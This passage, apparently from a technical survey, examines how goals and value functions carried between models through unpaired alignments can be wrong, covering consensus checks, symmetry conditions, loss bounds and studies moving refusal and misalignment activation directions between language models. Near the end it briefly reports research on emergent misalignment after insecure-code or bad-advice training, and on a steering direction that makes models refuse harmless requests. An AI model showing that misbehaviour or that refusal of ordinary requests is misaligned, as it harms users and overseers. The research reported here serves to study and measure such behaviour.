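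When each pair was fitted separately with the method of Schnaus and colleagues, 68 of the 105 fits failed. Running four shorter fits for each pair and seed and keeping the one with the best objective value still left 65 failures.

Most of these failures weren't ties. Yin and colleagues had saved the maps from 103 of the 105 separate fits. Of these, 48 had failed but were still clearly better than chance. For all 48, the search had missed a translation with a better objective value, which the solver reached in five steps when it started from a good translation. Another 17 of the saved maps had failed and were near chance. For 15 of them, the wrong translation had a better objective value than the good one, so more restarts can't fix the problem.

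Their own method, ConsensusAlign, uses the shared image and text spaces mentioned in the section on paired data. To build the image space, it joins each image's vectors from all the vision encoders into one vector, then compresses the result. It pools the text encoders in the same way. A single unpaired fit links the two pooled spaces and, combined with the Procrustes fits, gives a translator for every pair of encoders.

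None of the 105 resulting translators failed, and the average share of captions ranked above the true one fell from 14.6% to 1.0%. The search also became much easier. With a single starting point, the pooled method failed on 3 of 105 translators, while separate fits failed on 58 of 63.

Adding more models doesn't always help. When Yin and colleagues expanded the collection to 11 vision and 13 text encoders, the average error exceeded the failure threshold in four of five runs. Giving less weight to encoders that organised the items differently from the others fixed this. The pooled table of inner products is a weighted average of the individual encoders' tables, so pooling can break a symmetry that occurs in only some of the encoders. But if a relabelling leaves every encoder's table unchanged, it also leaves the average unchanged, and the tie remains.

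Yin and colleagues also developed a way to check any single translator without paired data:

1. Fit a quick reference translator separately for each of the 21 pairs.
2. To check a translator between one vision encoder and one text encoder, select the 12 reference translators that use neither of them.
3. Take 5,000 images and 5,000 texts, and use each selected reference to score every image against every text. Average the 12 tables of scores.
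4. Find the best one-to-one matching in the averaged table, and another in the table from the translator under test.
5. Calculate the agreement, which is the share of images that have the same text in both matchings.

The encoders have different dimensions, but the tables can be averaged because their rows and columns refer to the same images and texts. Random matchings would agree on 0.02% of the images. The 21 reference fits took 136 minutes on a 20-core processor, and checking all 21 pairs took another three minutes.

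The test covered 161 separately fitted translators, 124 of which had failed. Agreement separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.974, so a randomly chosen failure had lower agreement than a randomly chosen success 97.4% of the time. The fitting objective had an AUROC of 0.873.

However, the objective was better at comparing fits for the same pair and seed. In the six such groups that contained both failures and successes, it ranked every success above every failure, while agreement had an average AUROC of 0.944. Six groups is a small sample, but the result makes sense because some pairs of encoders fit more closely than others even when the translation is right. The objective is therefore a reasonable way to choose among restarts for one pair, while agreement is more useful for judging whether the chosen restart found a good translation.

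The references are also less independent than they seem, because several encoders belong to the same families, such as two sizes of the vision model DINOv2. When Yin and colleagues excluded references that used relatives of the encoders under test, the AUROC fell to 0.798, below that of the objective. Having fewer references explains only part of the drop, because random sets of the same size averaged 0.903. For someone who has only unrelated models to compare, the check will probably be weaker than it was with the full set of references.

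### Why an agreement threshold does not transfer

On the original image collection, an agreement threshold of 2.07% best separated failures from successes. It missed 16 of the 124 failures and wrongly flagged one success. The same threshold separated failures from successes perfectly on translations between English and Chinese sentences, where failed translators had an agreement of at most 0.28% and successful ones at least 7.7%.

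It worked badly on a combination of three smaller image-caption collections. It flagged 13 of the 20 successful ConsensusAlign translators as failures and missed the only one that had failed. It even flagged 12 of the 21 translators that Yin and colleagues had fitted using the true pairs.

Agreement depends on the quality of the references as well as that of the translator under test. On the combined collection, 18 of the 21 separate fits had failed, so most of the references were probably poor, and a good translator can't agree closely with a consensus of poor ones. In a test that matched molecules to their descriptions, all the references had failed, and the threshold flagged every successful translator fitted with true pairs.

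Measuring agreement relative to chance doesn't give a threshold that works for every collection either. Some failed English-Chinese translators agreed with the references 14 times as often as chance, while some successful translators on the combined image collection agreed only about 25 times as often. A safer approach is to check that the references agree with each other, then look for a clear gap between high and low scores within one collection.

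Comparing the references individually matters even more when the aim is to find ties. Suppose two translations fit equally well, and seven of the 12 references converged to one and five to the other. The matching from the averaged table will probably follow the majority. A translator in the minority will then have low agreement even though it fits just as well, and one in the majority will look reliable even though the data don't favour it. Saving each reference's matching and clustering the matchings by displacement would show both groups, and a single known pair may be enough to choose between the two translations.

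## Whether the remaining ambiguity changes what is valued

If the checks find several translations that fit equally well, the next step is to find out whether the goal depends on which one is right. In the corridor, the true and mirrored translations gave "stand at the right end" different meanings but gave "stand at either end" the same meaning. The same ambiguity can therefore be dangerous for one goal and harmless for another.

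### Carrying the goal through every candidate

Let $U$ be the value function on the old model's states, and let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be the near-optimal translations from new states to old ones. Each translation gives a candidate value function for the new model:

$$V_k(s) = U(\phi_k(s))$$

One translation per cluster is enough for a first look, but it's worth adding a few more from each in case the goal depends on fine details.

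The candidates can then be compared in three ways:

1. Values: find the largest difference between two candidates on any state.
2. Rankings: list the pairs of states that change order.
3. Actions: work out what the agent would do under each candidate.

Values can differ without changing any ranking, and rankings can change without affecting the agent's action, for example when two poor options trade places.

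The grey scale from the section on tolerances had four near-optimal matchings. A was correct, B swapped the two mid greys, C reversed dark and light, and D did both. Suppose the second model has a goal, and we use each matching to translate it to the first model. The goal might be to find the lightest shade, where a shade's value is its lightness divided by 100. Or it might be to find a shade far from mid grey, where a shade's value is the distance of its lightness from 50, divided by 50.

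| Comparison | "Lightest shade" | "Far from mid grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between A and B | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest difference between A and C | 1 | 0.04 |
| Largest difference between A and D | 1 | 0 |
| Best shade under A and B | White | Black or white |
| Best shade under C and D | Black | Black or white |

Reversing the scale ruins the goal of finding the lightest shade but barely affects the goal of avoiding mid grey.

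### The condition for a harmless symmetry

When the tie comes from an exact symmetry, there is a simple test. Let $\sigma$ be an automorphism of the old model, so that $\phi$ and $\sigma \circ \phi$ fit equally well. They carry over the same values exactly when

$$U(\sigma(t)) = U(t)$$

for every old state $t$ that $\phi$ reaches. In other words, the value must be constant across the states that the symmetry exchanges. If the symmetry $\tau$ is in the new model instead, the condition is $V(\tau(s)) = V(s)$, where $V$ is the value carried by any one of the tied translations.

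When there are several symmetries, any states that they can map to one another must have the same value. The 18 symmetries of the ring of nine hues can map any hue to any other, so a value function on single hues is safe only if it values all nine equally. Goals about relations between items can still be safe. For example, "choose two hues that are as different as possible" depends only on distances, which no symmetry changes.

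If a symmetry of a finite set changes any values, it must reverse the order of at least one pair of states. If it reversed no pair, one could list the states so that neither the original values nor the new ones decrease along the list. A symmetry only rearranges the values, so the two sorted lists would be identical and no value would have changed. The change therefore can't be a harmless rescaling, although it may affect only states that the agent would never choose.

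### What a wrong choice can cost

For approximate symmetries, and for ties that don't come from a symmetry, we can bound the loss. Suppose the agent chooses option $a$ because it is best under $V_1$, but $V_2$ is right and $b$ is the best option under $V_2$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $V_1$ and $V_2$ on any option. Then

$$V_2(b) - V_2(a) \le \big(V_1(b) + \delta\big) - \big(V_1(a) - \delta\big) \le 2\delta$$

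The last step holds because $V_1(b)$ can't exceed $V_1(a)$. Acting on one candidate when another is right therefore loses at most twice the largest difference between the two.

Here are two cases in which the translations swap the two best options:

| Values of the swapped states | Largest difference | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.88 (near-duplicates) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
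| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the near-duplicates, the bound is enough to justify ignoring the ambiguity. In the other case, the agent gets the worst outcome when it could have had the best. The bound there is 2, which is uninformative because no loss on this scale can exceed 1.

The bound can also be too high if one candidate's values are all higher by the same amount. If $V_2$ is $V_1$ plus 0.3, the bound is 0.6, but the agent makes the same choices and loses nothing. A tighter bound is the largest value of $V_2 - V_1$ minus its smallest value, which is zero in this example.

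For an agent that acts repeatedly, small differences add up. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[R]$$

If two candidate rewards differ by at most $\delta$ per step, optimizing the wrong one loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total discounted reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the loss is at most 4, compared with a total of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step.

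The formula also shows that a disputed state matters in proportion to the time a policy spends there. Checking only the agent's chosen policy isn't enough, because the agent may avoid a disputed state as a result of acting on the wrong candidate, while the best policy under the right candidate would stay there all the time.

All these bounds assume that one of the candidates is right. If the search missed the right translation, the actual loss can be much larger.

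### Linear value scores and flat axes

Many value functions for neural networks are linear in the model's activations. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the usual design of a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. The reward model is a transformer whose final layer computes $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation vector at the last token and $w$ is a learned direction.

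Suppose an orthogonal Procrustes fit maps a new model's activations into the representation where the value direction $w$ is defined. Let $x_i$ be an input's position along axis $i$ of the fit, and $w_i$ the weight of $w$ on that axis. The translated input's score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Flipping axis $i$ changes the sign of one term, so the score changes by $2|w_i x_i|$.

The data barely determine the sign of a very flat axis (one with a small singular value). The sign affects the score only if the value direction puts weight on that axis and the inputs have components along it.

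Take the earlier fit with singular values 10, 4 and 0.05. Suppose one response is at (1.0, 0.5, 0.3) along the three axes and another is at (1.1, 0.5, −0.1). The value direction has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on the first two axes:

| Weight on axis 3 | Scores before the flip | Scores after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 and 0.57 | 0.36 and 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.603 and 0.649 | 0.597 and 0.651 |

With a weight of 0.8, the flip reverses the preference. With a weight of 0.01, it makes almost no difference.

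An axis can have a small singular value because the paired items barely vary along it. Then $x_i$ is close to zero for inputs similar to those items, and the flip can change scores significantly only when new inputs extend further along the axis. The singular value can also be small because the items vary but their positions in the two models hardly correlate. The flip can then change scores even on inputs similar to the paired items, so $x_i$ should come from the inputs people will use the translation on.

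If the data leave a whole subspace free, rotations within it can also change the score, by up to $2\lVert w_F\rVert \lVert x_F\rVert$, where $w_F$ and $x_F$ are the parts of the value direction and the input in that subspace. In the earlier case of 500 pairs in 768 dimensions, a randomly oriented value direction has about 35% of its squared length in the free subspace.

### Averaging, preparing for the worst, or waiting for agreement

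When the candidate translations disagree about what to do, we can proceed in several ways. Suppose a building has a north room worth 1, a south room worth 0 and a hall worth 0.4. A symmetry swaps the two rooms and leaves the hall in place, so an upright translation and a mirrored one fit equally well.

| Place | Upright translation | Mirrored translation | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
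| North room | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| South room | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging gives the correct expected values if the two translations are equally likely. But it assigns both rooms a value of 0.5, even though the goal depends on the difference between them. The agent enters either room and is wrong half the time, and it has no reason to find out first which room is which. An agent that kept the two translations separate could calculate that finding this out first would raise its expected value from 0.5 to 1.

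The averaged goal also corresponds to a half-and-half blend of the two translations, which the data may reject, as they did in the corridor.

Planning for the worst case leads the agent to the hall. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar approach in reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans for the worst model among those close to its best estimate. Equally good translations can be very far apart, so this kind of caution sacrifices more value. On the ring of nine hues, the agent would value every hue only as much as the worst one. A loose tolerance makes this worse, because a single poor translation can lower the worst case for every option.

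The agent's choice can also depend on whether it takes the worst case for each place or for each plan. A plan that visits the north room and then the south room totals 1 under either translation. Adding the worst cases for the two rooms gives 0, so the agent would wrongly prefer two steps in the hall, worth 0.8. It can avoid this mistake by computing each plan's total under one translation at a time.

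Another option is for the agent to act only when all the candidates agree. Here they agree about the hall's value but not about the best place to go, so the agent would wait or ask. It needs to tolerate small differences, or it would also refuse to choose between the near-duplicates worth 0.90 and 0.88.

### A method that answers only when all mappings agree

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, used this last approach to translate questions into database queries. Their system learns which words correspond to which parts of a query and returns "don't know" unless every mapping consistent with the training data gives the same output.

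Suppose the training data contain "area of Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "cities in Iowa", each with its query. "Area" and "of" always occur together, so the data can't show which of them carries the meaning. The same is true of "cities" and "in", so four mappings fit the data. All four translate "area of Ohio" the same way, because its query is the query for "cities in Ohio" minus the one for "cities in Iowa" plus the one for "area of Iowa". The ambiguity would matter only for an input that contained one word of a pair without the other, such as "area" without "of".

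Let each row of $S$ count the words in one training question, and each row of $T$ count the parts of its query. A consistent mapping is a matrix $M$ with $SM = T$. If $M$ can be any real matrix, an input is safe exactly when its row of word counts is a linear combination of the rows of $S$. If the true mapping is among those considered, every answer the system gives is correct. No other method with that guarantee can answer more inputs, because at least two consistent mappings disagree on any unsafe input.

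Comparing two mappings is enough to detect disagreement within the infinite set of consistent real-valued mappings. The method picks one mapping from the interior of that set and a second at random from a small ball around it. If the consistent mappings disagree about some input, those that match the first mapping on that input form a lower-dimensional subset, so the second mapping has zero probability of being one of them.

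Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer it gave was right (100% precision). It identified the parts of the query for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%. The best parser at the time had 91.1% precision and recall. The real data violated some of the method's assumptions, so the theorem did not guarantee the perfect precision observed here.

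The two-mapping check doesn't carry over directly to near-optimal translations, because it depends on the set of mappings being convex and near-optimal matchings often form separate clusters. Two random draws could easily come from the same cluster and agree, so the comparison has to include every cluster.

Exact agreement also fails if real-valued mappings are allowed to miss the training data by a small amount. Khani and colleagues point out that any sufficiently small change to a mapping is then also acceptable, so no input gets a unanimous answer. A practical test for translations is to require that the candidates' values agree to within a margin, or that the candidates recommend the same action.

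### Imitation between different bodies

A translation can also carry a goal indirectly, by transferring the behaviour of an agent that already pursues it. Fickinger and colleagues did this in 2021 with Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning. The learner runs an episode, and a solver aligns it with a single expert demonstration. The learner receives a pseudo-reward at each step, which is higher when the distances within the two episodes match more closely. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises this pseudo-reward.

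A theorem on imitation learning assumes that there are maps between the expert's and the learner's states and actions that preserve distances, rewards, dynamics and starting conditions. If the expert behaves optimally, any learner that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to it has behaviour isometric to an optimal policy, though the learner's own behaviour need not be optimal. Isometric here means that a one-to-one map preserves all the distances between the states and actions that the two policies visit.

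| Expert | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | Point in the mirrored maze | Optimal route |
| Pendulum that swings upright | Pole on a moving cart | Optimal swing-up |
| Running cheetah | Two-legged walker | Walks forward or backward, depending on the seed |

In the maze, the condition for a harmless symmetry holds for whole policies. The walker fails it, because walking backward doesn't achieve the goal.

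Fickinger and colleagues rely on running several seeds, but they don't say how to identify the optimal one. The pseudo-reward can't be used for this, because isometric behaviours have the same distance to the demonstration. In their plots, all five seeds in each environment converged quickly and consistently on the pseudo-reward. Whether a seed is optimal depends on the walker's own task, whose reward the method never uses in training, so someone who knows that task has to supply the reward used to choose the seed.

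Another experiment suggests that a little outside information might be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Fickinger and colleagues gave a learner in a maze both the pseudo-reward and a real reward, which it received only for reaching the end. The real reward was too rare for an agent to learn anything meaningful from it alone, but with both, the learner did about as well as one that imitated a demonstration from its own maze. A similarly rare reward for moving forward might be enough to choose between the walkers, but the paper doesn't test this.

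The objective also doesn't depend on the order of events, so an episode played in reverse would match the demonstration equally well if the body could perform it. Adding the time step to each state, which the paper mentions for another purpose, wouldn't remove this symmetry, because the interval between two moments is the same length in both directions.

One can also choose the correspondence by hand so that a symmetry does no harm. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) used preferences learned on a one-legged hopper to reward a two-legged walker, matching both of the walker's legs to the hopper's single leg. As long as the match treats the two legs alike, confusing left with right can't change the reward. The resulting policies scored only a few points below those trained on the walker's own preferences. But such a correspondence can't represent any goal that distinguishes the legs.

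An ambiguity that is harmless for the current goal may matter for the next one, so it makes sense to test a translation on several goals. *RAIL* (2026) trains encoders that align a teacher's observations with a student's, then freezes them. It then trains new policies on the teacher's observations alone and runs them on the student. Across three environments, these policies matched or beat policies the student learned directly. In one environment, the new task changed which class of object earned a reward. A translation that confused the two classes would probably have failed this test.

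### Tests of directions carried between models

Most recent tests of value-related translations use language models. Researchers find a direction in one model's activations that controls or reveals some property, carry it to another model through a fitted map, and check whether it still works. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the directions a fit leaves poorly determined matter. They studied 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and fitted ridge regressions between them using paired activations.

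One of their directions controls refusal, so adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. They measured recovery, which is the carried direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own direction. They also carried a direction that picks out correct answers.

| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC (science questions) | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
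|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus unlabelled task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to recover 102% of the effect, while random directions recovered at most 1%. On ARC, the map recovered only 16% of the effect, even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction compares candidate answers, but those data contained questions without answers.

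Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a coverage score. Let $\delta$ be the direction to carry, $X$ the centred activations used to fit the map, and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty. The score is

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

The score is 1 if the direction lies entirely where the data vary strongly and 0 if the data never vary along it. It is a graded version of Khani and colleagues' rule that an input is safe when the training inputs span it. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

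The map fitted on ordinary questions scored 0.88 for refusal, so the poorly covered part, $\delta(I - S_\lambda)$, can be up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.88^2}$, or 47%, of the direction's length. A ridge map shrinks this part towards zero, but another map that fits the same data about equally well could send it almost anywhere. The 54% recovery is therefore for one map, and rival maps might give quite different figures.

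Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds, but each seed used new prompts and training data. For the map fitted on ordinary questions, recovery typically varied between seeds by about 6 percentage points for refusal and 22 for ARC. This variation comes from sampling, so it doesn't show how much recovery varies among equally good maps fitted to the same data.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, came closer to measuring this. They trained neural translators for 42 ordered pairs of models, with three random seeds each. The scores for how well translated activations matched the real ones had standard deviations of at most 0.002 across seeds. They also used the translators to transfer a probe that detects hallucinations. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 to 0.69 across groups of pairs, with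 standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.007.

This is mildly reassuring, but comparing three ordinary training runs is not the same as searching for different translations that fit equally well. Similar training may settle the directions that the fit leaves undetermined in similar ways each time, and averages over many pairs can hide large changes in a few. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred directions that make a model respond in a particular language from a small Gemma model to a larger one. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between, so an average would be misleading.

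Comparisons of rival maps also need random directions as controls. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) transferred a direction between models that was linked to the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. In 6 of 12 ordered model pairs, subtracting this direction reduced the number of responses with stray code by 13 to 46 out of 115. Random or orthogonal directions of the same size had comparable effects. In a case like this, very different maps could appear to agree because almost any disturbance changes the behaviour.

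Removing a wrong direction can also increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but removing one taken from a version of the same base model trained on insecure code increased it.

There is less evidence on rewards. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) transfers preferences from labelled English answers to unlabelled Korean ones by aligning their embeddings, but both languages share one reward model. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) transfers a reward between image models that already share a latent space, so no map between them is needed. None of these studies used a fitted map to transfer a trained reward head between two separate models.

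None of them searched for different maps with equally good fits and compared the values those maps carried over, either. For linear maps, this experiment would take little compute. Researchers could refit a ridge map with a penalty that pulls it towards a random matrix $B_0$ instead of zero, as described in the section on paired data. This changes the carried direction by exactly $\delta(I - S_\lambda)B_0$. They could then keep the maps whose fit stays within the tolerance, add each carried refusal direction to the target model, and compare how often it refuses. If the coverage account is right, the refusal rates should vary much more at a score of 0.88 than at the 0.995 that Armstrong and colleagues reached by adding task prompts.

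## When every check passes and the translation is still wrong

Even if a thorough search finds only one translation that fits well, so that no rival gives the goal a different meaning, that translation may still be wrong. The checks so far compare objective values or test how stable the best translation is. The objective contains only distances or costs, but whether "black" in one model means "black" in the other depends on what the representations are about.

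In an example with invented numbers, two models each place black, grey and white on a lightness scale, with black at 0 and white at 100. The first puts grey at 33 and the second at 73. The objective is again the squared mismatch in distance, averaged over the pairs of shades.

| Matching | Objective |
|---|---|
| Black and white exchanged, grey to grey | 24 |
| Black to grey, grey to white, white to black | 618 |
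| Every shade to itself | 1,067 |

There are only six matchings, so we can try them all. The one that swaps black and white fits best, and the correct one comes third. An agent using the best fit to look for the lightest shade would therefore choose black. The checks don't catch this error. Every relabelling changes each model's distances by at least 30%, so a symmetry test finds nothing. Restarts would return the same matching, and the next-best one is 25 times worse.

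This is an objective mismatch, where a wrong correspondence scores better on the objective than the right one. Here, one known pair that included black or white would show that the correspondence is wrong.

### Maps that score better than the true pairs

Of the 17 near-chance maps that Yin and colleagues fitted separately, 15 scored better on the objective than the good maps from their pooled method, ConsensusAlign. All 15 involve the same vision encoder, iBOT-B, combined with three text encoders and five random seeds, so they are closer to a single repeated failure than to independent ones.

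The mismatch was also narrow. The solver's score is the average similarity between matched items, so higher is better. Five solver steps from the good maps raised their average score to 0.5215, slightly above the 0.5198 that the wrong maps reached after the same number of steps. The good maps still lost in 12 of the 17 cases, and the extra steps doubled their error from 1.7% to 3.5%. (The error is the average share of texts that rank above the true match, so 50% is chance.)

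The gap was much wider on two other kinds of data, one pairing radiology images with sentences from reports and the other pairing molecules with written descriptions.

| Data | How the map was fitted | Error | Solver's score | Agreement with other encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Separately, without pairs | 46.6% | 0.456 | 0.03% |
| Radiology | Pooled, without pairs | 51.3% | 0.406 | 0.04% |
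| Radiology | With true pairs | 14.6% | 0.361 | 0.04% |
| Molecules | Separately, without pairs | 51.0% | 0.521 | up to 0.10% |
| Molecules | Pooled, without pairs | 48.4% | 0.455 | up to 0.16% |
| Molecules | With true pairs | 5.6% | 0.272 | up to 0.08% |

Maps no better than guessing scored higher than maps fitted with true pairs. This may be because an unpaired solver fits both the map and the matching, so it can align the dense parts of the two clouds regardless of what they contain. When a map is fitted with true pairs, the matching is fixed and can't be changed to compensate for differences in shape.

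Choosing the run with the best objective would discard the good maps here. More restarts can't help, and a proof of global optimality would show only that a wrong map has the best objective. Pooling the encoders didn't help either.

Cross-encoder agreement flagged all these maps, even those fitted with true pairs, because its reference translators had failed too. Low agreement was therefore a good reason to distrust the whole collection, but it couldn't identify the good maps.

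Tests that use true pairs still work. The most direct one measures a translation's error on true pairs not used in the fit. Another starts the solver from a map fitted with true pairs and tracks how the score and error change. On the molecules, five solver steps raised the score from 0.271 to 0.471 and the error from 5.6% to 18.8%, and the error rose for all 20 pairs of encoders.

A rising score alone doesn't show a mismatch. Yin and colleagues ran the same test on English and Chinese sentences. The score rose from 0.326 to 0.421, but the error rose only from 0.14% to 0.19%. Their unpaired method later worked well on those sentences.

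### Distortions that settle a tie the same way every time

A real tie can disappear from the data without anyone learning which translation is right. Suppose both models' true distances form the same table $S$, which has a symmetry $\sigma$. The measured tables are $S + E$ and $S + F$, where $E$ and $F$ are distortions. Let $F_\sigma$ be $F$ with its items relabelled by $\sigma$. The two tied matchings then have the objectives

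$$L(\text{correct}) = \lVert E - F \rVert_F^2, \qquad L(\text{mirrored}) = \lVert E - F_\sigma \rVert_F^2$$

The mirrored matching fits better whenever $E$ resembles $F_\sigma$ more than it resembles $F$. If $E$ and $F$ are independent random noise, each matching is equally likely to fit better. Measuring again with fresh noise can reveal the tie by changing which matching fits better.

A systematic distortion makes the same matching fit best each time. Suppose that, in the ring of nine hues, the greens are unusually bright in the first model's images and the reds are unusually bright in the second's. Brightness then sets one hue apart in each model, so the matchings that send green to red fit best. Two of the 18 symmetric matchings do this, and both are wrong. Another distortion in each model could leave only one best-fitting matching.

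Restarts would all match green to red, and so would resampling, because every resample contains the same bright greens. Collecting more images in the same way makes the wrong answer look more certain. Exposing the error requires varying the suspected cause, for example by randomising brightness, and checking whether the matching changes.

### Runs and translators that share a mistake

Agreement between several translators is weaker evidence that they are correct if they could all share the same error. Yin and colleagues took one separately fitted translator at a time and used the known matches between encoders of the same kind to extend it to all 21 encoder pairs. Of 103 starting translators, 64 produced sets with an average error above the 5% failure threshold. With one exception, a set failed exactly when its starting translator had failed. The 21 translators in a failed set would probably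 agree closely with each other, since they all contain the same wrong map.

Sharing training data has a milder effect. When Jiang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset, the classifiers' error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times their disagreement rate. When both classifiers were trained on the same data, the error rate was up to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, because some shared errors did not show up as disagreement.

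One way to test for shared mistakes is to add translators that differ in the suspected common factor, such as the solver, the training data or the family of encoders. Several translators built from one fit should count as a single piece of evidence.

### Penalties that decide the answer

Ridge penalties and entropic smoothing can make a solution unique even when the data allow many. One can test for this by changing the strength of the penalty, or by changing the units or coordinates of one representation in a way that shouldn't matter.

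For the earlier photographs where every dog stands on grass, ridge regression gave the dog and grass features a weight of ½ each. Suppose someone records the grass feature in units half as large, which doubles its values. The weights must now satisfy $a + 2b = 1$, and the penalty, the sum of their squares, is smallest when $a = \tfrac15$ and $b = \tfrac25$. A photograph of a dog on a sofa then translates to a dog feature at one fifth strength instead of one half. The photographs are the same, so the change comes entirely from the penalty.

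A penalty on how far a translation moves its inputs can select a wrong translation as consistently as a right one. Suppose two models store temperature on an axis from −1 to 1, with hot at 1 in the first model and at −1 in the second. If temperatures are spread evenly along the axis, $G(x) = x$ and $G(x) = -x$ fit equally well without paired examples. The penalty always selects $G(x) = x$, which turns hot into cold. If the second model's axis is reversed before fitting, the penalty still selects $G(x) = x$, but this now maps hot to hot, so the data did not determine which meaning was selected.

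### A better translation that no run found

A solver can appear to have converged even though a better translation exists. Yin and colleagues found 48 failed fits in which the search had missed a better translation. Five more steps changed the scores of these fits by less than 0.0006, but the missed translations scored 0.563 on average, compared with 0.538 for the fits.

The search also missed a better translation in 35 of the 38 successful fits, so even good translations usually weren't the best available. The practical test is to start the solver from another method's candidates as well as from new random points.

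Theory gives reasons to expect such gaps. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random Graph Alignment Problem* (Du, Gong and Huang, 2023) studies how to match two unrelated random networks so that the most links coincide. It proves that in fairly dense networks, no "stable" algorithm can reliably find matchings close to the best one. Roughly, an algorithm is stable if a small change in its input changes its output only a little. Agreement among many runs of such an algorithm therefore can't rule out a better matching. The theorem concerns unrelated networks, though, and a strong real correspondence can make the search easier.

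### Items with no counterpart

A transport plan with fixed row and column sums has to match every item, including those with no counterpart. If one model doesn't represent animals, the plan still matches the other model's representation of a dog picture to something in the first model.

Yin and colleagues tested this by removing captions from one side of their data and leaving the images unchanged. With all the captions, their pooled method had an average error of 0.6% to 1.2%. Removing every caption of an image that mentioned animals, about 22% of the texts, raised the error to between 4.4% and 6.0%. Depending on the seed, 3 to 19 of the 21 translators then failed.

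When they also removed vehicles and food, bringing the total removed to about 48%, every translator failed. One run ended with an error above 50%, so true captions tended to rank below wrong ones.

If someone has labelled the items, comparing the categories on each side can reveal one that is missing from the other. Another test is to remove a known category from one side and see whether the check results change. Removing everything related raises the more basic problem of how good the best match looks when there is no correct match to find.

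### Phantom alignment between unrelated networks

Fishkind, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *The Phantom Alignment Strength Conjecture*, study this problem for networks, where two nodes are either linked or not. A matching disagrees on a pair of nodes if they are linked in one network but their partners aren't linked in the other. Let $\mathcal{D}(\pi)$ be the number of disagreements and $\bar{\mathcal{D}}$ its average over all matchings. The alignment strength is

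$$\text{strength}(\pi) = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{D}(\pi)}{\bar{\mathcal{D}}}$$

An average matching has a strength of 0 and a perfect one has a strength of 1. The best matching between unrelated networks has a strength above 0, because a solver can find a matching that happens to have few disagreements. Fishkind and colleagues call this phantom alignment strength.

Let $\varrho$ be the true correlation between the networks. The conjecture is that there is a phantom level $\hat q$ such that the best matching has

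$$\text{strength} \approx \begin{cases} \varrho & \text{if } \varrho > \hat q, \text{ and the matching is correct} \\ \hat q & \text{if } \varrho \le \hat q, \text{ and the matching is very different from the true one} \end{cases}$$

To estimate the phantom level, Fishkind and colleagues matched pairs of unrelated random networks with 500 to 4,000 nodes. When half of all possible links were present (a density of 0.5), the results closely followed the curve $1.47\sqrt{\log n / n}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and the logarithm is natural. For 1,000 nodes, this gives

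$$1.47\sqrt{\frac{6.908}{1000}} = 1.47 \times 0.0831 \approx 0.12$$

The curve gives about 0.16 for 500 nodes and 0.07 for 4,000.

An ordinary significance test would make even a strength of 0.12 look overwhelming, because it doesn't account for the solver selecting from 1,000! possible matchings. A network of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs, and a random matching disagrees on about half of them, with a standard deviation of 353. The best matching found has about 30,500 fewer disagreements than that average, a gap of 86 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary for a single matching chosen in advance.

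The null test they recommend accounts for this choice:

1. Generate two independent random networks with the same number of nodes and density as the real ones, and the same number of nodes whose partners are known.
2. Match them with the same solver, and calculate the strength on the nodes whose partners are unknown.
3. Trust the real match only if its strength exceeds this value by a margin chosen in advance.

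The real and null matches need the same solver because the phantom level depends on how well the solver searches. If the real match is the best of 320 restarts, the null match should be too. A theorem by Du and colleagues implies that the best possible match between large unrelated networks has a strength of about $2\sqrt{\log n/n}$, or 0.17 for 1,000 nodes. That is hard to reconcile with the conjecture's claim that the solver's phantom level equals that of the exact best match. But the theorem covers only networks whose density shrinks as they grow, so it doesn't strictly refute the conjecture at a density of 0.5.

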